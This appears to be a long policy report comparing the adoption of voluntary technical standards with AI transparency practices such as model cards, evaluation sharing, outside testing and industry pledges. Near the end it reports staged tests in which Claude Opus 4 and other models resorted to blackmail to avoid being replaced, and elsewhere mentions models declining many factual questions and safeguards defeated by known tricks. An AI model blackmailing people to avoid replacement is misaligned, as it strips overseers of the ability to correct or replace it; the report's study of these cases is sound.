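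Technical quality had little effect on early success. WEP, the original encryption for Wi-Fi, used its cipher badly but spread widely, because anyone could turn it on for their own network and there was no alternative. Multicast, which lets a sender reach many receivers with a single stream, was efficient in many respects but never spread between networks, because every router along the way had to support it while the main benefit went to the applications.

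Thaler and Aboba considered protocols that nobody deploys or uses, but not protocols that companies adopt dishonestly. That may be because a badly implemented network protocol often fails to connect, whereas a false privacy promise causes no technical error.

The World Privacy Forum focused on enforcement in its history of privacy self-regulation. It compared P3P to the US Commerce Department's Safe Harbor Framework, under which companies declared that they met European privacy standards, and concluded that both lacked the rigour and compliance to serve their purpose. P3P had broader backing than most of the schemes in the history, including support from consumer groups and the White House, but neither the standard nor any trade association provided a way to enforce it.

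The Forum also discussed why companies took part, which the engineers' study largely leaves out. It quoted Simson Garfinkel, who thought companies were using P3P to delay privacy laws and wrote in 2000 that "P3P isn't technology, it's politics". A company that adopts a standard to head off a law has less reason to keep using it once the threat of that law fades, even if the standard works.

### Objections to the comparison

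PGP, P3P and Do Not Track are famous partly because they failed. Finding the same obstacles in all three proves little unless successful standards lacked those obstacles. Creative Commons, HTTPS and the successes in Thaler and Aboba's study help test this, but in every case the people making the comparison already knew the outcome. Thaler and Aboba wrote that they had included only enough cases "to justify the conclusions", and the World Privacy Forum called its history *Many Failures*.

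A fairer test would take every specification published in a given year, rate each one's incentives before looking at its adoption, and then check which ones spread. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before judging a protocol, but HTTPS would still have looked like a disappointment after twenty.

The five cases also cannot separate the effects of defaults, costs, penalties and checks, because these often changed together. Comparisons within a single case are stronger evidence. The same registrars completed DNSSEC where registries offered discounts but not elsewhere, and the same websites cut targeting cookies more in response to Global Privacy Control than to Do Not Track. Firefox's two modes allow a similar comparison of defaults. No equally close comparison exists for stand-alone benefit, so the evidence for its importance is the pattern across cases and Ozment and Schechter's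 model.

Another objection is that some of these standards may have deserved to fail, so the comparison cannot assume they were technically sound. In a narrow sense, a standard is sound if it does what its specification promises when everyone implements it correctly. DNSSEC meets this test, and so does PGP for the contents of messages, although PGP lacks protections that newer tools offer. P3P meets it only in part, because its short policies could make an honest site look worse than it was. The Do Not Track signal worked, but advertisers and advocates never agreed on what websites should do when they received it. DNSSEC and PGP are therefore the best examples of sound standards that did not spread.

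A technically sound standard may still not be worth adopting. Some experts think this is true of DNSSEC, and many people see no need to encrypt their email. Low adoption may mean that a standard is worth little, but it may also mean that the benefits go to people other than those who have to adopt it. HTTPS had a low share of the web before 2015, but most of the web adopted it once certificates were free and automatic and browsers had begun to penalise sites without it. What it protected had hardly changed, so its earlier low share was weak evidence that most websites did not need it.

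### Five questions for any voluntary standard

The histories suggest five questions to ask before expecting a voluntary standard to spread. For HTTPS, the answers changed greatly with conditions, while the standard stayed much the same.

1. **Does it help the first adopter alone?** HTTPS always did, because browsers already supported it, but in 2014 the owner of a small blog would hardly have noticed the benefit.
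2. **Who pays, and who benefits?** In 2014 the site's owner paid, mostly for the benefit of visitors. Sponsors now pay for most certificates.
3. **What happens if nobody acts?** In 2014 a site stayed unencrypted. Many hosts now set up HTTPS without asking the owner.
4. **Who checks?** The visitor's browser has always checked the certificate on every visit, so a false claim fails immediately.
5. **What does refusal cost?** In 2014 it cost at most a slightly lower place in search results. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked people for permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS for the first time.

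## Model cards from 2018

Model cards resemble the older standards more closely than the other two AI safety practices do. A developer fills in a set form about its own model and publishes it with the model, much as a website published a P3P policy. The form was voluntary when researchers at Google proposed it in 2018, and it still is for most models.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) responded to failures that came to light only after companies had deployed their models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems had disproportionately high error rates for darker-skinned women. Developers published so little about where their models failed that buyers could hardly have known about these errors.

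### The nine sections of the original card

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a card of one or two pages, with these sections:

| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | What the model is for, who should use it, and which uses are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment or surroundings that may change how well it works |
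| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why that way |
| Evaluation data | Which data the developer tested it on |
| Training data | The same for the training data, or at least how it was spread across groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations such as age and sex |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks and possible harms |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user should know |

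"Model Cards for Model Reporting" puts the most emphasis on breaking down results by group. Suppose a smile detector is right on 97% of photos of lighter-skinned people and 77% of photos of darker-skinned people. If nine in ten test photos show lighter-skinned people, its overall accuracy is 95%, and a card with only that number would hide the gap between the groups.

Developers could adapt a card's sections to their model, and Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques. They hoped that cards would also help their publishers by making it easier for users to choose the right model. If cards became standard, they would have a network effect, because users could compare models side by side.

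### From model card to system card

OpenAI published short model cards for its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. For the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023, it published "system cards" instead. A system card covers the whole product, including the filters and instructions around the model. GPT-4's system card was about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120.

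System cards differ from the 2018 model card in subject as well as length. Mitchell and colleagues were thinking mainly of classifiers, such as a detector of toxic comments, and worried about unequal error rates. System cards concentrate on what a general-purpose model could do if misused or acting on its own initiative, such as helping to make a biological weapon, hacking into computers or deceiving its users. They hold far more test results than the 2018 template required. But each company chooses its own tests and headings, so readers can seldom compare two system cards line by line.

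### How many models have a card

The best counts of model cards come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The earliest large counts are in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) and *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). Later figures are in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024), *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

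| Date of data | Models counted | Share with a card | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | All 55,280 | 40% | Oreamuno and colleagues |
| October 2022 | All 74,970 | 43% | Liang and colleagues |
| September 2023 | Those with at least three likes | Just under 90% | Schölzel |
| 2025 | All 1.86 million | 67% | Laufer and colleagues |
| January 2026 | The 500 most downloaded | 99.6% | Chae and colleagues |

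The share of all models with cards rose from 40% to 67% in about three years, while the number of models grew more than thirtyfold. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) similarly reports that over 31% of models lacked a card in March 2025. Cards were more common among popular models from the start. In October 2022, the 43% of models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

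The cards were often incomplete. Oreamuno and colleagues examined a random sample of 378 cards and found that 94% had a section on model details, 58% on training data, 52% on intended use and 7% on metrics. Only one card covered ethical considerations. Liang and colleagues searched all 32,111 cards for keywords and found that 74% covered training, 17% limitations, 15% evaluation and 2% environmental impact. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations and 47% evaluation.

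More recent studies also find that a model can have a card without having a useful one. Chae and colleagues, who also searched for keywords, found safety information for 75% of the 500 most downloaded models. Much of it was general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, with no explanation of how anyone had tested this. The amount of safety information depended mainly on the developer. Meta and Google tended to write more and Alibaba's Qwen team less, while a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, of 100 cards, over 90% described the model's architecture and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses.

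The largest recent study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), covers the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of all models on the site. The study used a tool to extract a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model, from each model's page. On average, these lists were 19.5% complete for the fields that belong in a model card. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of models and a safety assessment for 9.8%.

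The tool caused some of these gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which cannot be right. *Learning From the Best* (2026) closely read 18 popular cards and found that 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's method may affect which fields appear. The 16.7% for limitations is close to the 17% that Liang and colleagues found in 2022, but the two teams counted different models in different ways, so the similarity does not show that the rate has stayed the same.

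### Defaults and rewards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that developers can publish a model without a card, but the site makes it easy to start one. According to its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, anyone who creates a card on the website sees a form with the most important metadata fields, such as the licence, and a button that imports a template with placeholders in each section.

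*Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) explains that the designers of a similar template for datasets filled it with the placeholder "More Information Needed" to encourage authors and other users to replace the text. Many never do. Hugging Face's training software also drafts a card automatically and leaves the same sort of placeholder under headings such as intended uses. In the sample of 378 cards from 2022, 31% had an empty intended-use section.

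Automatically generated text probably accounts for part of the growth in the number of cards. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derivative models, which people make by adapting an existing model, had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". On average, a derivative's card was about half as long as the original model's. Yahoo's automatic P3P policies similarly raised the number of declarations without anyone thinking about their content.

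Uploaders are more likely to complete the fields that benefit them. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that visitors can filter models by metadata such as task, language and training dataset, so a model without these is harder to find. In Erfan's data, 73% of models had a licence and 39% named a dataset, but only 16.7% described limitations. Effort may matter as much as benefit. Choosing a licence from a menu takes seconds, whereas a full card, according to Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, needs input from the developer, a project organiser and someone who can analyse the model's effects on society, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. A hobbyist project usually has only the developer.

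Liang and colleagues tested whether good model cards increase downloads. One of them wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or only a few lines, spending about 40 minutes on each. They tracked weekly downloads for three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models that they left unchanged as a comparison. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately. The experiment was small and short, but it suggests that a card has a modest stand-alone benefit, at least for models people already use.

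### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Leading companies mostly publish their cards on their own websites, so the Hugging Face counts are a poor measure of what they disclose. The best measure is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release.

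Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the scores by an average of nearly ten points.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest at 14. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023.

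The drop from 58 overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also set stricter standards. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

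The group of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The nine companies that appeared in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. The six-point fall includes the effect of the new indicators.

Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but did not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Stricter questions probably don't fully explain these drops, since IBM and Writer improved under the same questions. Companies were also less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

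Wan and colleagues concluded that a company's score mostly reflects how much it cares about transparency, since no industry-wide pressure pushes companies either way. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers probably ask more questions before they buy. If so, they provide some of the enforcement that consumers do not.

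### Late and missing cards

Several leading models came out in 2025 without the usual documents. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it posted a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. British lawmakers criticised the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

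OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

A delayed card still helps researchers but comes too late for people who adopt the model in its first weeks. GPT-4.1 shows another weakness of voluntary cards. The company that would have to write the card also decides whether the model is important enough to need one.

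### Developers' reasons for withholding information

The most common reason for withholding details about a model is competition. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Rivals could learn from those details, but a model card can describe intended uses, known failures and test results without them, which is why Mitchell and colleagues saw no conflict with trade secrets.

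IBM went much further and gave enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data. This shows that a commercial developer can do so, but IBM had less to lose than OpenAI or Google would because its models do not compete with the strongest ones.

The security argument is strongest for tests of dangerous abilities. Publishing the questions a model answered correctly about making a pathogen could help someone make it, and describing the safeguards in detail could help people get around them. Developers can limit this risk by publishing scores and methods but not the questions. Security does not explain other omissions. For example, no company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, even though a model that has already seen the questions will get a misleadingly high score.

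Developers rarely mention lawsuits, but the risk of them must influence what they disclose about data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a full list of training sources would make it easier to file such cases.

Some companies declined to take part in the 2025 index for reasons unrelated to secrecy. One did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business that sells to other companies, and a third was too busy.

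### Disclosure laws in the United States and Europe

California was the first US state to legally require disclosure from leading AI developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have more duties.

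Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means roughly the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A system card that contains all this is enough, so the law set minimum contents for a document developers already tended to publish.

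Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also covers incident reporting. A false statement about catastrophic risk can be a violation, and P3P never had an equivalent rule in practice. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. Penalties apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation.

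SB 53 has counterparts in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act covers smaller developers too. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. For models already on the market, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Most of the required documentation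 goes to regulators and customers, not the public.

For a year, nobody could fine a company for ignoring these duties. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

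As Chae and colleagues point out, both laws are aimed mainly at models above a threshold of computing power. A typical model on Hugging Face is far below both thresholds, so its card is still voluntary, as model cards were in 2018. Chae and colleagues want a minimum of safety disclosure for all open models, regardless of popularity.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as "high" risk for cyberattacks. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's published framework required safeguards at that level against the model acting on its own aims, and the company had not put them in place.

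OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only for models that had both strong hacking skills and the ability to work independently over long periods, and that it had no evidence the model had the second ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its risk rating. This is an advantage of written declarations, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones, since a company that promises less has less to violate. Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework.

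### Model cards and the five questions

The five questions drawn from the earlier standards have different answers for a hobbyist and for a large frontier developer.

| Question | Hobbyist on Hugging Face | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it help the first adopter alone? | A little, through search and perhaps downloads | A little, mainly with business customers |
| Who pays, and who benefits? | The uploader pays in time, and users benefit | The developer pays in staff time and secrecy, and customers and the public benefit |
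| What happens if nobody acts? | Software may write a partly empty card | The company breaks the law in California |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Regulators can, after release |
| What does refusal cost? | Almost nothing | Up to $1 million per violation in California and 3% of turnover in the EU |

Model cards have spread much further than P3P did, and the first three answers help explain why. A card brings its author some benefit, nobody else has to act, and software can write much of it. The sections that matter most for safety benefit the author least and are most often missing.

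The new laws penalize large developers that publish nothing. They do less to ensure accuracy, because a regulator who reads that a model failed a test of its ability to help with weapons cannot tell from the card how hard the test was. Someone outside the company has to see the test or run one on the model to find out.

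## Sharing AI evaluations from 2023

Developers can share AI evaluations by publishing results in a format that lets readers compare them, giving outside testers access to a model before release, or exchanging findings with rival developers. Since 2023, many companies have pledged to do some or all of this, but the three practices have different drawbacks for developers and have spread unevenly.

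### Publishing results in a common format

Two testers can give the same model very different scores on the same test. LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, scored 63.7 on a widely used knowledge test in one case and 48.8 in another, because the testers used different software. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, proposed a shared file format that makes such differences visible. Each test run gets one file, which records:

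- who ran the test, and whether they work for the model's developer
- which model they tested, and through which service or software
- the settings, such as how much randomness they allowed in the answers
- the scores, and whether a high score is good or bad
- optionally, every question and answer

Testers rarely have to fill in the file by hand. Software converts the output of three common testing programs, including the UK government's Inspect, and a checking tool looks for missing or malformed entries before the file enters a public database on Hugging Face. The format allows gaps, so volunteers can also add old results from papers and leaderboards.

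By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, but very few came from leading developers. The research-paper site alphaXiv was the source of 71% of the results. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, only Google and Amazon appear among the 27 sources, with 124 results between them.

Volunteers can copy published scores, but they cannot recover details that nobody published. About 98% of the results do not state which service ran the model. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public website on top of the database and audited about 102,000 results. Over 96% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, outsiders gave these settings in 16.6% of cases and developers in none.

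In the database, 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had a score from only one party, so there was nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported scores, these differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. The database is not a random sample of all AI testing, but it probably covers the best-known models and tests well.

The website lists models whether or not their developers take part. *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide from EvalEval, the group behind both projects, explains that a model's page also shows what its developer left out. A developer that does nothing therefore gets a page with visible gaps, which is a small penalty for not reporting.

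### The STREAM standard for dangerous abilities

Tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon need more explanation than a single score. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up 28 criteria for reporting such tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under these criteria, a developer should report, among other things, a sample question, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on during the test, the scores of human experts, and the result that would have ruled the danger out. STREAM comes with a three-page template.

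Some of these details could help an attacker, so the developer can withhold them from the public, show them to an independent party such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. STREAM measures only how well a developer describes a test, so a full description of a poor test could still get top marks.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria assessed, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and none of the reports met the other seven. The best-described test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, though they let the companies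 dispute the ratings. The reports came out before the standard, so the results show how far developers had to go, not how many have adopted it.

The missing details can change how readers interpret a score. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, the same as its older model o1, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used a version with only one right answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

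Government institutes have given testers similar advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends stating a test's purpose and method, the exact system tested and the uncertainty in the results. Like STREAM, this guidance is optional.

### Outside testing before release

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December.

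In such a test, the company lets the institute use a near-final version of the model. The institute runs its own tests, for instance on hacking or biology, and tries to get round the safeguards. It sends its findings to the company, which decides whether to change the model or release it as it is. The institutes published their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet about four weeks after the release. Publicly known tricks had defeated the built-in safeguards in most of the US institute's attempts.

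Of the 16 companies that had signed the White House's 2023 commitments, only OpenAI and Anthropic had such an agreement with the US institute by the end of 2024. Later participation is harder to count. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models, but the administration did not publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent in September, advocacy groups asked President Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government early access to models.

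Under these agreements, the tester doesn't have to rely on the developer's account, as the reader of a published document does. But the developer can decline or withdraw, and it sets the release date. Reed and colleagues note that testers sometimes work under severe time pressure.

### Exchanges between developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts at misuse, and dangerous new abilities. If one company finds a prompt that gets round its safeguards, for example, it can warn the others before attackers try the same prompt on their models.

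Five of the 13 companies in the transparency index belong to the Forum. The non-members include xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Every member joined the agreement at once because there were only six to persuade, and each gains from the others' warnings. Ozment and Schechter call this coordination. The exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members share.

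OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published the results on the same day in August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse.

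Each company published some unflattering findings about itself and its rival. Both warned that the comparison was imperfect because each knew its own models better. Only two of the Forum's six members took part, and competition interfered even with their cooperation. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, but said that access for safety testing could continue.

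### Four rounds of pledges

Governments have encouraged these practices mainly by asking companies to sign pledges.

| Pledge | Companies | Notable absences | Outside testing | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers | For major new models | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Apple, Alibaba, DeepSeek | "As appropriate" | Safety framework by February 2025 |
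| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon, all Chinese developers | An external auditor for each company | None at first, then December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | Google, Meta | "Where appropriate" | None |

Seven companies signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test major new models for dangerous abilities with the help of independent experts, to join a forum for sharing information, and to publish their safety evaluations. The promises about models covered only those more powerful than the company's best existing model. The text did not name anyone to check whether companies kept these promises.

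The Seoul commitments, which companies made at a summit in South Korea, were the only ones of the four with Chinese signatories, such as Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework identifying the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below an intolerable level. Outsiders could check whether companies met the deadline for this pledge. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signatories.

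President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI's president and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a committee of its board review the reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

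Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the companies, which are to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

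Supporters of self-regulation welcomed the accord with reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step that left other questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter rules on who may do it, but the question is fair. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid the strict ones. P3P had a similar problem, as sites with a privacy seal had more errors in their policies than government sites did.

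France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that neither the United States nor China had signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak. The Call sets no shared risk limits for judging test results.

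Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four pledges. They were also the two companies that had US testing agreements in 2024 and that tested each other's models. Companies may therefore mostly sign pledges they were already willing to carry out.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether companies had kept the first of these pledges. They split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shared information with a government, and searched for evidence in documents that the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

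The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The Forum's published guidance may have helped its members, but they are also the largest developers and had more reason to do this work anyway.

The average score was very low for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The study's summary gives the average as 17%, while the main text gives 22.9%. The individual scores support 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three indicators, and the remaining two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

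A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Yet for every indicator on weight security, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it. The scores could also be too generous. Some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they produced neither. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US institute, but the researchers found evidence of only seven using any forum to share information about risks.

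The researchers blamed part of the problem on how the White House had written the commitments. It is unclear what counts as "advancing privacy" or "protecting children", and vague wording was a main reason the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. Some promises also made little sense for some signatories, such as protecting model weights when a company mostly does not build models. Wang and colleagues recommended precise promises, tailored to each kind of company, with public evidence of compliance. The study could not show how much the pledge had changed companies' behaviour, so even a perfect score might only mean that a company had promised to carry on as before.

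### Why a developer might keep bad results to itself

The five questions give different answers for the three practices.

| Question | Results in a common format | Outside testing before release | Exchanges between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help the first adopter alone? | Hardly, and a bad result may hurt | Yes, through expert advice and credibility | No, because it takes at least two |
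| Who pays, and who benefits? | The developer pays, and buyers and researchers benefit | The developer and the tester pay, and the public benefits | Members do both |
| What happens if nobody acts? | Volunteers copy out whatever is public | Only the developer tests the model | Each developer has to find the same flaws itself |
| Who checks? | Anyone with access to the model and the test | The testers | Nobody outside the group |
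| What does refusal cost? | Visible gaps on a website | Little | The other members' warnings |

A developer that publishes a bad result alone can look worse than a rival with the same problem. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a staged test, often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, and the story made headlines around the world. A month later Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Most of the publicity had gone to Anthropic, which looked for the problem and reported it first. It is unclear whether Anthropic lost any customers over this, but other companies could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to look for such problems.

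Buyers could reverse this incentive by treating silence as bad news. Suppose three developers have run the same safety test and scored 9, 6 and 3 out of 10. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that each scored the average, 6, so the top scorer gains by publishing its 9. Buyers then assume an average of 4.5 for the other two, so the second developer gains by publishing its 6, and buyers can infer that the third scored 3. Economists call this process unravelling.

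Sharing evaluations works only if buyers care about the score, know that each developer ran the test, and can trust the numbers. Most scores come from one source, without the settings needed to repeat the test. An insurer or a large customer could get around this by requiring the same outside test from every developer before signing a contract, much as Visa and Mastercard required HTTPS from online merchants. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to use any.

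### Making outside tests compulsory

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a binding version in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

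A legal duty would remove the disadvantage of going first, because every developer it covered would face the same tests. A company also couldn't skip a test because it expected a bad result. After three years of voluntary pledges, companies still decide for themselves whether to sign, whom to hire as auditor and when to release.

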